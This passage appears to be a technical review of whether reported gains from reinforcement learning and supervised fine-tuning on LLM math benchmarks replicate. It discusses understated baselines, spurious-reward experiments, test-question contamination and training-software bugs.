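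In April, Hochlehnert and colleagues reported that only DeepScaleR had robust gains across benchmarks. The October results are more favourable to RLVR. FastCuRL and DisCO, like DeepScaleR, had significant gains on at least three benchmarks, and Nvidia's Nemotron-RR improved on all six. These gains are unlikely to result from testing so many models, because if none of the methods worked, chance would produce on average less than one result below p = .01 among all the comparisons for this baseline.

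The early failures therefore do not show that RLVR cannot improve a distilled model. Results were also mixed for the larger DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B. Sky-T1-mini had no significant gain over it, but Skywork-OR1 gained 8.4 points on AIME'24 and 10.7 on AIME'25, and improved significantly on five of the six benchmarks.

### RLVR on base models

Gains over base models survived much more often, especially on the larger benchmarks. The table gives accuracy for models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The last row is Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of the same base model.

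| Model | MATH500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.3 | 17.3 | 29.0 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9 | 30.1 | 39.3 |
| LIMR | 76.5 | 34.9 | 39.3 |
| Oat-Zero | 79.4 | 34.4 | 43.8 |
| Sky-T1 | 85.2 | 34.7 | 52.1 |
| LUFFY-Zero | 87.9 | 34.1 | 54.9 |
| Alibaba's instruction-tuned model | 82.9 | 35.0 | 41.3 |

All fifteen reinforcement-learning gains in the table have p < .001. But SimpleRL-Zoo, LIMR and Oat-Zero scored below Alibaba's instruction-tuned model in most comparisons, so Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded in April that ordinary instruction tuning remained superior. However, Sky-T1 and LUFFY-Zero, which the team added later, clearly beat Alibaba's model on MATH500 and OlympiadBench, though LUFFY-Zero was also trained on solutions it did not generate. Alibaba's tuning also included reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not separate the two kinds of training.

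Open Reasoner Zero started from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and reached 83.9% on MATH500, compared with 59.7% for the base model and 77.3% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. It beat the instruction-tuned model by large margins on five benchmarks but scored lower on Minerva (31.6% against 34.9%), although the April paper states that it won by large margins on every benchmark.

The baseline scores changed between the April and October versions of the re-test. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 3.3% to 8.0% on AIME'24 and fell from 64.6% to 59.7% on MATH500. Open Reasoner Zero's score on AIME'24 stayed at 19.7%, so its gain over the baseline shrank from 16.4 points to 11.7. Base models are hard to measure because they often fail to follow the requested answer format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu later used the re-test's scores to check the starting accuracies in other reinforcement-learning papers. Prabhu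 had also worked on the re-test.

### SFT on reasoning traces

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the written reasoning, or reasoning traces, of stronger models produced the largest gains. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 12.3% on AIME'24 and 77.3% on MATH500. OpenThinker, which was trained from that model, scored 30.5% and 88.3%, and a later version, OpenThinker3, scored 66.7% and 95.9%. Both improved significantly on all six benchmarks. Smaller efforts had less certain results at this size. For example, s1.1-7B gained 6.7 points on AIME'24, but the gain was not significant in the paired test.

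In April, Hochlehnert and colleagues reported that OpenThinker2 scored only 81.6% on MATH500 and 46.9% on OlympiadBench, below the original OpenThinker. They attributed this to overfitting on the benchmarks that its developers had reported. The revised scores from October are 94.4% and 70.6%, well above OpenThinker's.

The re-test's results wrongly list Eurus-2-PRIME under SFT, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as its baseline. The re-test's overview of training methods lists it as a reinforcement-learning model built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the paper that introduced it is titled *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*. Against Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its gain on MATH500 rises from 2.8 to 15.8 points, but its 6.4-point gain on AIME'24 becomes a 2.0-point loss. The OpenThinker gains are much larger, so the case for SFT does not depend on this model.

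It is harder to conclude that SFT is the better method, because the SFT models in this group learned from much stronger models and started from one that had not yet learned to write long solutions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B had already received this kind of training before the reinforcement-learning teams began, and it scored 28.7% on AIME'24, compared with 11.3% for the Qwen model it came from. Light-R1 applied more SFT to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B and had no more success than most of the reinforcement-learning teams. The AIME'24 score rose by 0.7 points, and none of the six gains was significant.

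### From AIME'24 to AIME'25

If a method improves reasoning in general, its gain should carry over to the next year's exam. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that gains from reinforcement learning often shrank on AIME'25, which they described as overfitting. The table compares gains for 7B models trained from Qwen models.

| Model | Training | Gain on AIME'24 | Gain on AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMR | RLVR | 10.0 | −0.9 |
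| Oat-Zero | RLVR | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, from Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | RLVR | 11.7 | 12.0 |
| LUFFY-Zero | RLVR with outside solutions | 6.0 | 14.6 |
| s1.1 | SFT | 6.7 | 13.7 |
| OpenThinker | SFT | 18.2 | 18.7 |
| OpenThinker2 | SFT | 40.7 | 33.7 |

LIMR and Oat-Zero fit the overfitting explanation well. A team can overfit without training on the test questions, for example by keeping whichever version of its model scores best on AIME'24. Leaked questions are another possible cause. But reinforcement learning does not always produce this pattern, since Open Reasoner Zero kept its whole gain and LUFFY-Zero's more than doubled.

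Among models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, much of the shrinkage may reflect AIME'25 being harder than AIME'24. The average gain of the twelve such models, including the two L1 models, falls from 4.6 points on AIME'24 to 3.2 on AIME'25. The baseline also falls, from 28.7% to 22.3%, so the average relative improvement is nearly the same, at 16% and 14%. The gains of FastCuRL and STILL-3 shrank more than the average, but each exam has only 30 questions, so a difference of a few points between two gains is weak evidence about any one model.

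### Higher accuracy without more solvable problems

Even a gain that survives replication may not mean the model can solve new problems. Researchers test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Reinforcement learning can raise pass@1 by making the model more likely to produce correct solutions it already sometimes found. In that case, pass@k for a large k stays the same, or falls if the model loses some of its less common approaches. This fall is called diversity collapse.

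On AIME'24, DeepScaleR beat its baseline in this comparison by 9.0 points at pass@1, but by only 0.6 at pass@5 and 0.2 at pass@10. The SFT model s1.1-7B's lead over its baseline grew with more attempts, from 5.7 points at pass@1 to 10.9 at pass@5 and 13.5 at pass@10. In April, Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded from these and similar results that there was no diversity collapse. In October, they tested up to about 128 attempts and reversed that conclusion for reinforcement learning. With many attempts, DeepScaleR and FastCuRL fell below their baseline on AIME'25, Minerva and OlympiadBench, while the SFT models tested stayed above theirs.

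DeepScaleR still improves on its baseline for a user who needs one reliable answer, but the baseline may be the better choice if the user can sample many answers and check them.

### Models with 32 billion parameters

The October revision extended the same tests to larger models. DAPO, a reinforcement-learning method applied to the base model Qwen2.5-32B, raised accuracy from 8.0% to 43.0% on AIME'24 and from 2.3% to 32.3% on AIME'25. All six of its gains had p < .001, so reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can also succeed on larger base models. s1.1-32B, trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reached 61.3% on AIME'24, compared with 15.7% for the instruction-tuned model it started from.

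Further training was again less reliable when the starting model already reasoned well. INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, and scored 75.2% on AIME'24, compared with QwQ's 76.3%. It had no significant gain on any benchmark. However, SFT in the larger version of Light-R1 raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B's score from 67.0% to 76.7% on AIME'24 and from 55.3% to 68.7% on AIME'25.

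## Understated baselines and leaked test questions, 2025 to 2026

In spring 2025, several teams reported that reinforcement learning improves a language model's mathematics even when the rewards contain little or no information about the right answers. In the most surprising case, random rewards seemed to raise a Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, mostly because the untrained model's score was unusually low. The gain shrinks to about 6 points against a standardized baseline and disappears when the untrained model gets a prompt that suits it. About half of the reported gain from training with correct rewards remains. The Qwen models had also probably seen many of the MATH-500 questions during pretraining.

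### One example, confidence and random rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) normally uses thousands of problems. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reported that training repeatedly on a single problem can be enough to improve reasoning. Other teams trained models without an answer key, rewarding them for confidence in their own output.

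Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, went further. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, sampled 16 attempts at each problem, and changed only the rule for giving rewards:

- With correct rewards, an attempt earned 1 if its final answer was right.
- With majority rewards, it earned 1 if it matched the most common of 64 answers from the untrained model.
- With incorrect rewards, the training used only problems where that most common answer was wrong, and an attempt earned 1 for giving the wrong answer.
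- With format rewards, it earned 1 for putting any answer in a box, the usual way to mark a final answer.
- With random rewards, it had a 50% chance of earning 1 whatever it contained.

The untrained model scored 49.4% on MATH-500. Training with correct rewards raised its score by 29.1 points, incorrect rewards by 24.1 and random rewards by 21.4. But random and incorrect rewards did little to improve Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes lowered their scores.

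Shao and colleagues also tried one-example training on ten models and found that it often failed outside the Qwen family. However, their version left out a term of the original training objective and brought Qwen2.5-7B to only 54.8% on MATH-500, while the original team's released model scored 71.2% in the same test. Some of the failures on other model families could therefore come from a weaker version of the method.

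*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improves performance in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a specially constructed problem works better still. These are the developers' own results. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined the claims about single examples and inaccurate rewards, and attribute the conflicting conclusions to how well a model fits the task before training.

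### A starting score of 49% or 64%

Chandak and colleagues examined seven widely shared papers of this kind, including the ones on random rewards and on single examples, and three on confidence. Without running any models themselves, they compared each paper's reported score for the untrained model with the score in Qwen's official releases or in the standardized re-test by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers reported far too low a score for the untrained model. In quite a few, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model does when properly tested.

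A prompt format, answer extractor, temperature or length limit that does not suit the model can lower its score. Bugs in training software can also produce a weak baseline, but here the model was fine and only the test was faulty.

In the central case, the standardized re-test gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B 64.3% on MATH-500, not 49.4%. The random-reward model finished at 49.4 + 21.4 = 70.8%, so its gain becomes

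70.8 − 64.3 = 6.5 points

and the retained gain is 6.5 ÷ 21.4, or 0.30. The next table makes the same correction for every kind of reward.

| Reward | Reported gain | Final score | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 29.1 | 78.5 | 14.2 |
| Majority | 27.1 | 76.5 | 12.2 |
| Correct, one example | 26.0 | 75.4 | 11.1 |
| Incorrect | 24.1 | 73.5 | 9.2 |
| Random | 21.4 | 70.8 | 6.5 |
| Format | 13.8 | 63.2 | −1.1 |

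Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the paper, made a similar estimate and concluded that some of the claimed gain remains. The timing of the random-reward gain supports the correction. After 150 steps, halfway through training, the model trained with random rewards had reached 65.0%, about what it scored on the standardized test before training.

The standardized score is in line with those in two other training papers, *Absolute Zero* and *SimpleRL-Zoo*, which measured 64.8% and 63.6% on the 500-question subset of MATH. A reader pointed out that Qwen's own report gives only 55.4% for this model, but that figure is for the full MATH collection.

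Some of the other comparisons in the reanalysis are less even, because Qwen's official scores come from prompts with worked examples, while many of the papers report scores for trained models prompted without them. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few examples in the prompt, which require no training.

### Would a better test also raise the trained model's score?

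The corrected gain compares two models under two test procedures. If the better procedure also added 15 points to the trained model's score, the original gain would return in full. A reader raised this objection in an online discussion of the reanalysis, and came to think that the seven papers gave too little evidence for their conclusions. The three authors agreed that someone should test both models under one procedure, but said that, as far as they knew, the teams had not released the checkpoints (saved copies of the trained models) needed for this.

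That obstacle was partly gone by June 2025, because the one-example team had released the trained Qwen2.5-7B model that scored 71.2%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the untrained Qwen2.5-7B at 59.7%, which would make the gain 11.5 points. With the 41.6% baseline that Shao and colleagues measured, the gain would be 29.6 points.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the objection directly. It repeated the random-reward training with the same setup, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 again rose sharply, so the reported gain was reproduced. Before training, the model scored 50.6% with Qwen's chat template and 72.2% without it. A base model has never seen the template used in conversation. Wu and colleagues concluded that most of the apparent improvement came from the model getting used to the template, since training only brought it to about the level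 it already reached without one.

The choice of prompt can therefore make the random-reward gain almost any size. The table lists published scores for the same untrained model on MATH-500.

| Test of the untrained model | Score | Gain from random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default prompt (Shao and colleagues) | 49.4 | 21.4 |
| Chat template (Wu and colleagues) | 50.6 | 20.2 |
| Standardized re-test (Hochlehnert and colleagues) | 64.3 | 6.5 |
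| Answer begun with "Let's solve this using Python." | 64.4 | 6.4 |
| Meaningless filler text added to the prompt | 68.8 | 2.0 |
| No template (Wu and colleagues) | 72.2 | −1.4 |

The lower rows somewhat overstate the untrained model's performance because they use prompts chosen for their high test scores. But leaving out the template is a simple default for a base model and didn't take a long search to find.

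Like the direct test, two other comparisons suggest that a better prompt would add much less to a trained model than to the base model, although neither involves the random-reward model itself. Removing the template raised the base model's score by 21.6 points but raised that of Alibaba's instruction-tuned version by only 1.4. In the standardized re-test, three other models trained from the same base with correct rewards scored between 76.5% and 79.4%. Shao and colleagues measured 78.5% for their own model trained with correct rewards, so their procedure does not seem to have understated trained models' scores by anything close to 15 points.

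The random-reward gain does not survive by the definition used here, because no one has independently reproduced it against a correctly measured baseline. The gain from correct rewards survives at about half its reported size.

Of the original authors, the Spurious Rewards team came closest to replying, in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, which says that the team's results hold across several prompts. It also reports the filler-text result in the table, which was higher than the result for any existing prompt the team tried, including the one from the standardized re-test. The team thus concedes that the starting score depends greatly on the prompt. Shao and colleagues' abstract, revised in February 2026, still gives the gain as 21.4 points but adds that such gains may "not reflect genuine capability improvements".

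### How learning the answer format looks like better reasoning

An evaluation harness gives credit only for answers it can find. The measured score is therefore roughly

measured accuracy = share of answers that are right × share of right answers that the harness can read

Suppose a model solves 70% of the problems but puts only 70% of its right answers in the required box. Its measured accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. If training teaches it to use the box every time, its score rises to 70%, a gain of 21 points, although it solves the same problems. Shao and colleagues' format reward, which ignores whether the answer is right, produced a gain of 13.8 points.

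In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO and scored its answers twice to separate gains in correct answers from gains in formatting. The strict score required the right answer inside the markers used in training, while the lenient score required only the right answer. Short training raised the strict score from 5.0% to 17.5% and the use of the markers from 9.2% to 53.3%, but the lenient score changed much less.

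To check that format caused the gain, the researchers looked for patterns of internal activity that training had strengthened. Most were related to arithmetic symbols, line breaks and the boundaries between steps. They then strengthened the same patterns in the untrained model without changing its weights. This raised the strict score to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's, and again barely changed the lenient score. These results are for the best of several strengths they tried, so a small part of the improvement may be luck.

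Longer training gave a different result. After another 2,000 steps, the model used the markers 98.3% of the time, and its lenient score had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%. Format cannot explain that rise, but the estimate is not very precise. All of these percentages correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 120, which suggests a test of that size. The standard error of the 10.8-point difference would then be about 6 points, assuming the two sets of answers are independent.

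Format matters less on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with correct rewards and raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Under ordinary sampling, 12.2% of the untrained model's AIME responses contained no final answer. If those responses had been right as often as the others, the model's accuracy would have been 10.0 ÷ 0.878 = 11.4%. On that assumption, missing answers explain only about 1.4 points of the 9.3-point gain.

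Part of the remaining gain also needed no training. The trained model nearly always began its responses with "Alright". When Zhang and colleagues made the untrained model begin with that word, its accuracy rose to 13.2%, which recovered 35% of the whole gain. They recovered 90.5% of the gain by letting the trained model choose about 4% of the tokens, at places where the two models preferred different ones. This made the responses roughly twice as long. Much of what training added was therefore how to begin a response and when to continue it, and the untrained model could carry out the steps in between.

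*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes another effect that can be mistaken for better reasoning. Training can make a model guess confidently at questions it used to leave unanswered. Some guesses are right, so accuracy goes up, but the wrong ones are harder for users to spot.

### Random rewards as a control

The version of *Spurious Rewards* for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, recommends that future studies include spurious rewards as a control. A team would train one copy of the model with correct rewards and another with random ones, using the same problems and number of steps. A gain that appears in both copies cannot come from information in the rewards.

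Comparing correct rewards with random rewards avoids dependence on the starting score. On MATH-500, training with correct rewards led to a score of 78.5% and training with random rewards led to 70.8%, both measured with the same prompt. Correct rewards therefore added 7.7 points over random ones, whether the untrained model's score should have been 49% or 72%. On AIME'24, the difference was 5.1 points.

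Random rewards are not a neutral placebo, however, because GRPO can change a model systematically even when the rewards are noise. Since GRPO measures each reward against the group's average, random rewards have an average advantage of zero, and one would expect the updates to cancel out. They do not, because of a safeguard called clipping. Clipping looks at the ratio between a token's new probability and its old one. Once this ratio leaves a range around 1, here 0.8 to 1.2, the algorithm ignores any update that would push it further out, but it keeps updates that pull it back in. With random rewards, the average push on a token is

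- upward if the ratio is below 0.8,
- zero if it is between 0.8 and 1.2,
- downward if it is above 1.2.

The average push on a token turns downward only when its probability exceeds 1.2 times its old value. For a token with an old probability of 0.85, that threshold is 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so the average push on this token is never downward. For a token with an old probability of 0.02, the threshold is only 0.024. Over many steps, the model therefore does more of what it already tended to do.

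Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias in a much simpler setting, where a program chose between two actions that were equally good on average. When trained with GRPO, the program came to favour whichever action it had been more likely to choose at the start. This did not happen with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm.

Whether this helps depends on how the model already tends to answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 95%. Llama models wrote no code, so training could not strengthen that tendency. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, the share of answers with code did not rise in the same way, although a few of those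 runs still improved, apparently by chance.

Code cannot fully explain the gains. Shao and colleagues repeated the training but withheld the reward from any answer that contained Python. The gain from format rewards disappeared, but the MATH-500 gain from incorrect rewards was as large as before. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives a larger role to entropy, which is how widely a model spreads its probability over different tokens. It argues that clipped training under random rewards mainly changes the entropy and that the model learns nothing from the rewards.

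### Completing the test questions from memory

Wu and colleagues suspected a different problem, that models were recalling the answers. They gave models the first 60% of each test question and let them continue. A model that has never seen a question is very unlikely to reproduce the rest word for word. The table shows the share of questions that each of three base models completed exactly.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-14B-Base | Llama3.1-8B |
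|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 43.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 48.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME'24 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME'25 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

This is strong evidence of contamination on the first three benchmarks. The Llama results show that few of the questions are easy to guess, and the Qwen models' zeros on newer tests show that they are not simply good at completing mathematics questions. Contamination varies among the older tests, since the Qwen models could complete almost nothing in Minerva.

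The models also often gave the right answer without seeing the whole question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions correctly from the first 60% of each question, compared with 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. On AIME'24 it got four of 30 right whether it saw the whole question or only the first 40%. On AIME'25 it got five right with the whole question and none with 60% or less.

Leaked questions can raise the scores before and after training equally, which produces no gain. They do produce a gain if training makes the memorized answers easier to recall. With the chat template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered only 20.2% of the MATH-500 questions when given the first 60% of the text. The template seems to interfere with recall as well as reasoning, so training that overcomes it could restore both. The better baselines of 64% and 72% therefore partly measure memory. They are still the right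 baselines for judging what training adds, but they overstate how well the model reasons.

### Random rewards on newly generated problems

Before 2025, researchers had built new versions of GSM8K to test for memorization. GSM1k consists of newly written problems in the same style, and GSM-Symbolic changes the names and numbers in existing ones. Some models scored lower on these than on the original. Both projects tested models without training them further, while Wu and colleagues examined whether a gain from training depends on leaked questions.

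They wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps from random numbers and operations, so no model could have seen the problems. Few answers are exact, because most are long decimals. The researchers therefore gave partial credit during training:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| ÷ |b|, 1)

where a is the model's answer and b the correct one (a tiny constant prevents division by zero). If the correct answer is 100 and the model gives 100.4, the reward is 1 − 0.2 − 0.002 = 0.798. An answer that is far off earns nothing.

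Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, until its average reward exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought slight gains on five-step problems, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the model learning the format. Those gains mostly vanished on ten-step problems. Reversed rewards, which punished good answers, quickly ruined the model's performance.

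Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main reason random rewards seemed to work on MATH-500. Their experiment does not quite establish this, because the new problems also differ from MATH-500 in requiring only long, exact calculation. A habit such as writing Python code without running it may help less with such problems. Wu and colleagues also found that random-reward training changed the wording of answers less on MATH-500 than on the new problems. This is consistent with recall, but a model may also change its wording less on any familiar kind of problem. Shao and colleagues had found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when the numbers in well-known questions change, which memorized answers alone cannot explain.

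*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memory explanation with measurements inside the model. After training with spurious rewards, the model became more certain of its answer tokens but modeled the question text less well. The study also identified a circuit, a group of connected components, that retrieves memorized solutions. This evidence is partly circular, because the tests treated every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked.

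The dispute over why random rewards seemed to work matters less once the baseline is correct, because that leaves a gain of at most a few points to explain.

### Gains from correct rewards on newer exams

New competitions provide unseen questions that are closer to the original benchmarks. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points on AIME'24, which the model could partly recite. On AIME'25, which was written after the model's training, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and all the other kinds changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

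Zhang and colleagues trained a model with correct rewards and tested it on the same exams. They removed duplicates of the 2022 and 2023 exams from their training problems and chose the final version of the model without looking at any test score.

| AIME exams | Untrained | Trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 and 2023 | 8.9 | 15.6 | 6.8 |
| 2024 | 12.5 | 23.1 | 10.6 |
| 2025 | 9.8 | 22.9 | 13.1 |

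The gain is largest on the newest exam, where it should be smallest if leaked questions had produced it. However, with 30 questions per exam, the differences between years could be chance. The untrained model, Qwen3-4B-Base, could not complete any AIME'25 question when given the first 60% of its text.

The same training recipe also worked outside the Qwen family. It raised MATH-500 scores by 13.3 points for each of two Qwen3 models and by 13.1 points for Llama-3.2-3B. Wu and colleagues found little sign that Llama3.1-8B, a larger Llama model, had memorized MATH-500. If the gains had depended on leaked questions, Llama's would probably have been much smaller.

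Training on generated problems can also improve scores on ordinary benchmarks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, trained models on logic puzzles with invented words that ask for the one statement that follows from a list of facts. Average accuracy on eight mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks rose by up to 10.66 points. The models cannot have memorized the puzzles, though they may have learned something about answer formats.

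AIME'25 is a clean test for Qwen2.5 because the model is older than the exam, but later models may be trained on the questions and their published solutions. Using a program to generate new problems avoids this but tests a narrower skill.

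## Faulty training baselines behind newer methods, 2025 to 2026

A baseline can be too low because the tests understate what the untrained model can do, as in the random-reward papers, or because of a mistake in the baseline's training. In 2025, several teams combined supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in a single stage, and reported higher accuracy than with SFT followed by RLVR. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found that software bugs had weakened several baselines. With the bugs fixed, SFT followed by RLVR did better on mathematics than all five combined methods they examined, although one of the five stayed ahead on other subjects. Smaller studies of GRPO, the usual RLVR algorithm, suggest that small models learn about as well without some of its parts.

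### SFT and RLVR in a single stage

The standard recipe is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a stronger model's solutions, followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR alone works poorly on hard problems because GRPO, an RLVR algorithm, provides no training signal when every attempt at a problem fails. SFT alone does not reward the model for solving problems in its own way. Mixed-policy methods are designed to combine the strengths of both. A policy is whatever produces the answers, here either the model in training or the stronger model.

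*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LUFFY, a mixed-policy method that trains on eight solutions per problem, seven from the model itself and one from DeepSeek-R1. A solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, so the model imitates R1 most on problems it cannot yet solve. If all seven of the model's attempts fail, the average is 1/8, which gives the R1 solution an advantage of 0.875 and each failed attempt −0.125. If six of the seven succeed, the average is 7/8 and the R1 solution's advantage drops to 0.125.

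A simple version of this method improved quickly and then levelled off, because it mainly reinforced the parts of R1's solutions that the model already found likely. If the model gives one of R1's tokens a probability p, the size of the update is proportional to p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 for p = 0.5 but only 0.0099 for p = 0.01. LUFFY multiplies this by 0.1 ÷ (p + 0.1)², which changes the two values to 0.069 and 0.082, so the unlikely token now counts slightly more than the likely one.

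Four other methods combine the two kinds of training differently:

- ReLIFT alternates between RLVR and SFT, and uses SFT for problems the model has failed to solve.
- SRFT, from *SRFT* (2025), applies both kinds of training to every batch and uses entropy to set their weights.
- Prefix-RFT, from *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling*, gives the model the beginning of an expert solution and lets it write the rest.
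- HPT, from *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), uses SFT on a problem when all attempts fail and GRPO otherwise.

All five teams used the same training set of about 46,000 problems with R1 solutions. Yan and colleagues reported that LUFFY raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks to 50.1%, compared with 48.2% for SFT followed by RLVR, 45.5% for RLVR alone and 44.1% for SFT alone. LUFFY's lead over SFT followed by RLVR was much larger on three tests of science and general knowledge, at 57.8% to 44.8%. (Their text gives that lead as 16.1 points, but the scores in their table differ by 13.0.)

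### Two bugs in the training software

During SFT, the software computes a gradient, which shows how to change the model's weights to make the example solutions more likely. A batch of 64 long solutions may not fit in memory at once, so the software splits it into micro-batches, adds up their gradients, and passes the sum to the optimizer, which changes the weights. DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, can save graphics memory by moving the optimizer to the computer's main processor. In that mode, a bug passed on only the first micro-batch's gradient. If the software split 64 solutions into eight equal micro-batches, only eight of the solutions affected the update.

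DeepSpeed's developers introduced the bug in September 2024 with *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*, a change meant to correct another error in the same code. According to *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, Limozin's 2026 correction, someone commenting on the earlier change had already pointed out the problem. Similar errors have turned up since. *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step* corrects one in which the software silently kept only the last part of the gradient. In another, DeepSpeed versions 0.18.6 to 0.18.10 gave different results for different micro-batch sizes, even when the total batch was the same.

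The other bug was in OpenRLHF, a training program that uses DeepSpeed. SFT should minimize the average loss (a measure of prediction error) over all the tokens in a batch. OpenRLHF instead averaged the loss within each part of the batch and then averaged those averages. NVIDIA's *Loss functions in NeMo RL*, a page of software documentation, illustrates this error with two micro-batches of 10 and 6 tokens. Suppose the average loss is 0.2 in the longer one and 1.0 in the shorter one:

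correct average = (10 × 0.2 + 6 × 1.0) ÷ 16 = 0.5

average of averages = (0.2 + 1.0) ÷ 2 = 0.6

Each token in the shorter micro-batch counts about 1.7 times (10/6) as much as a token in the longer one. If one solution had 500 tokens and the other 8,000, the ratio would be 16. The method probably came from pretraining software, where both calculations give the same result because the software packs text into pieces of equal length.

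Limozin and colleagues measured the damage by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SFT three times under each condition. They also trained it with verl, a separate program that does not use DeepSpeed. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

| SFT software | Average accuracy | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 | 0.8 |
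| Averaging fixed | 49.1 | 0.9 |
| Optimizer fixed | 53.4 | 0.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| verl | 53.8 | 0.1 |

The optimizer bug clearly caused most of the drop in scores. The averaging bug's measured effect is less than 1 point, which could be chance with three runs per condition. The close match between the repaired software and verl is good evidence that no other large bug remains in either.

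The optimizer bug lowered the baselines but not the new methods' scores, because the mixed-policy teams ran their own methods in verl. Early versions of verl did have the averaging bug, until a fix in November 2025, so that bug may have slightly lowered some of the new methods' scores too. Yan and colleagues trained their SFT baseline with OpenRLHF and DeepSpeed, and the Prefix-RFT team took its SFT baselines from the LUFFY paper. The ReLIFT team used Llama-Factory, which can also trigger the DeepSpeed bug, but has not released its exact settings. The HPT team did not describe its SFT setup in detail. Several of these papers probably share the same error, so their results do not independently confirm one another.

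The SRFT team trained its SFT baseline with a learning rate (the size of each update) one-tenth of what the other teams used. SRFT's published scores average 55.9% on the benchmarks in the table, 6.2 points above the SFT baseline in its own paper but only 2.1 points above the verl baseline.

The bugs may not fully explain LUFFY's weak baseline either. On the five mathematics benchmarks in the table, Yan and colleagues' published SFT scores average 44.7%. Limozin and colleagues got 49.3% with both bugs present and 54.8% with both fixed, so the bugs explain only about half of the 10-point difference. Yan and colleagues may have split their batches into more micro-batches, which would have made the optimizer bug discard more of the data.

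### SFT followed by RLVR, with the bugs fixed

Limozin and colleagues ran 500 steps of RLVR after correct SFT. They retrained LUFFY and ReLIFT once each, with the averaging bug fixed. They used the published scores for the other three methods. The table gives average accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the six mathematics benchmarks and on the three tests of other subjects.

| Method | Mathematics, published | Mathematics, re-test | Other subjects, published | Other subjects, re-test |
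|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | – | 52.2 | – | 52.4 |
| SFT, then RLVR | – | 57.0 | – | 59.9 |
| SFT, then 50 steps of RLVR | – | 55.6 | – | 59.2 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 46.3 | 57.8 | 58.0 |
| ReLIFT | – | 48.8 | 59.5 | 56.2 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | – | 58.4 | – |
| HPT | 52.7 | – | 59.0 | – |
| SRFT | 53.2 | – | 62.5 | – |

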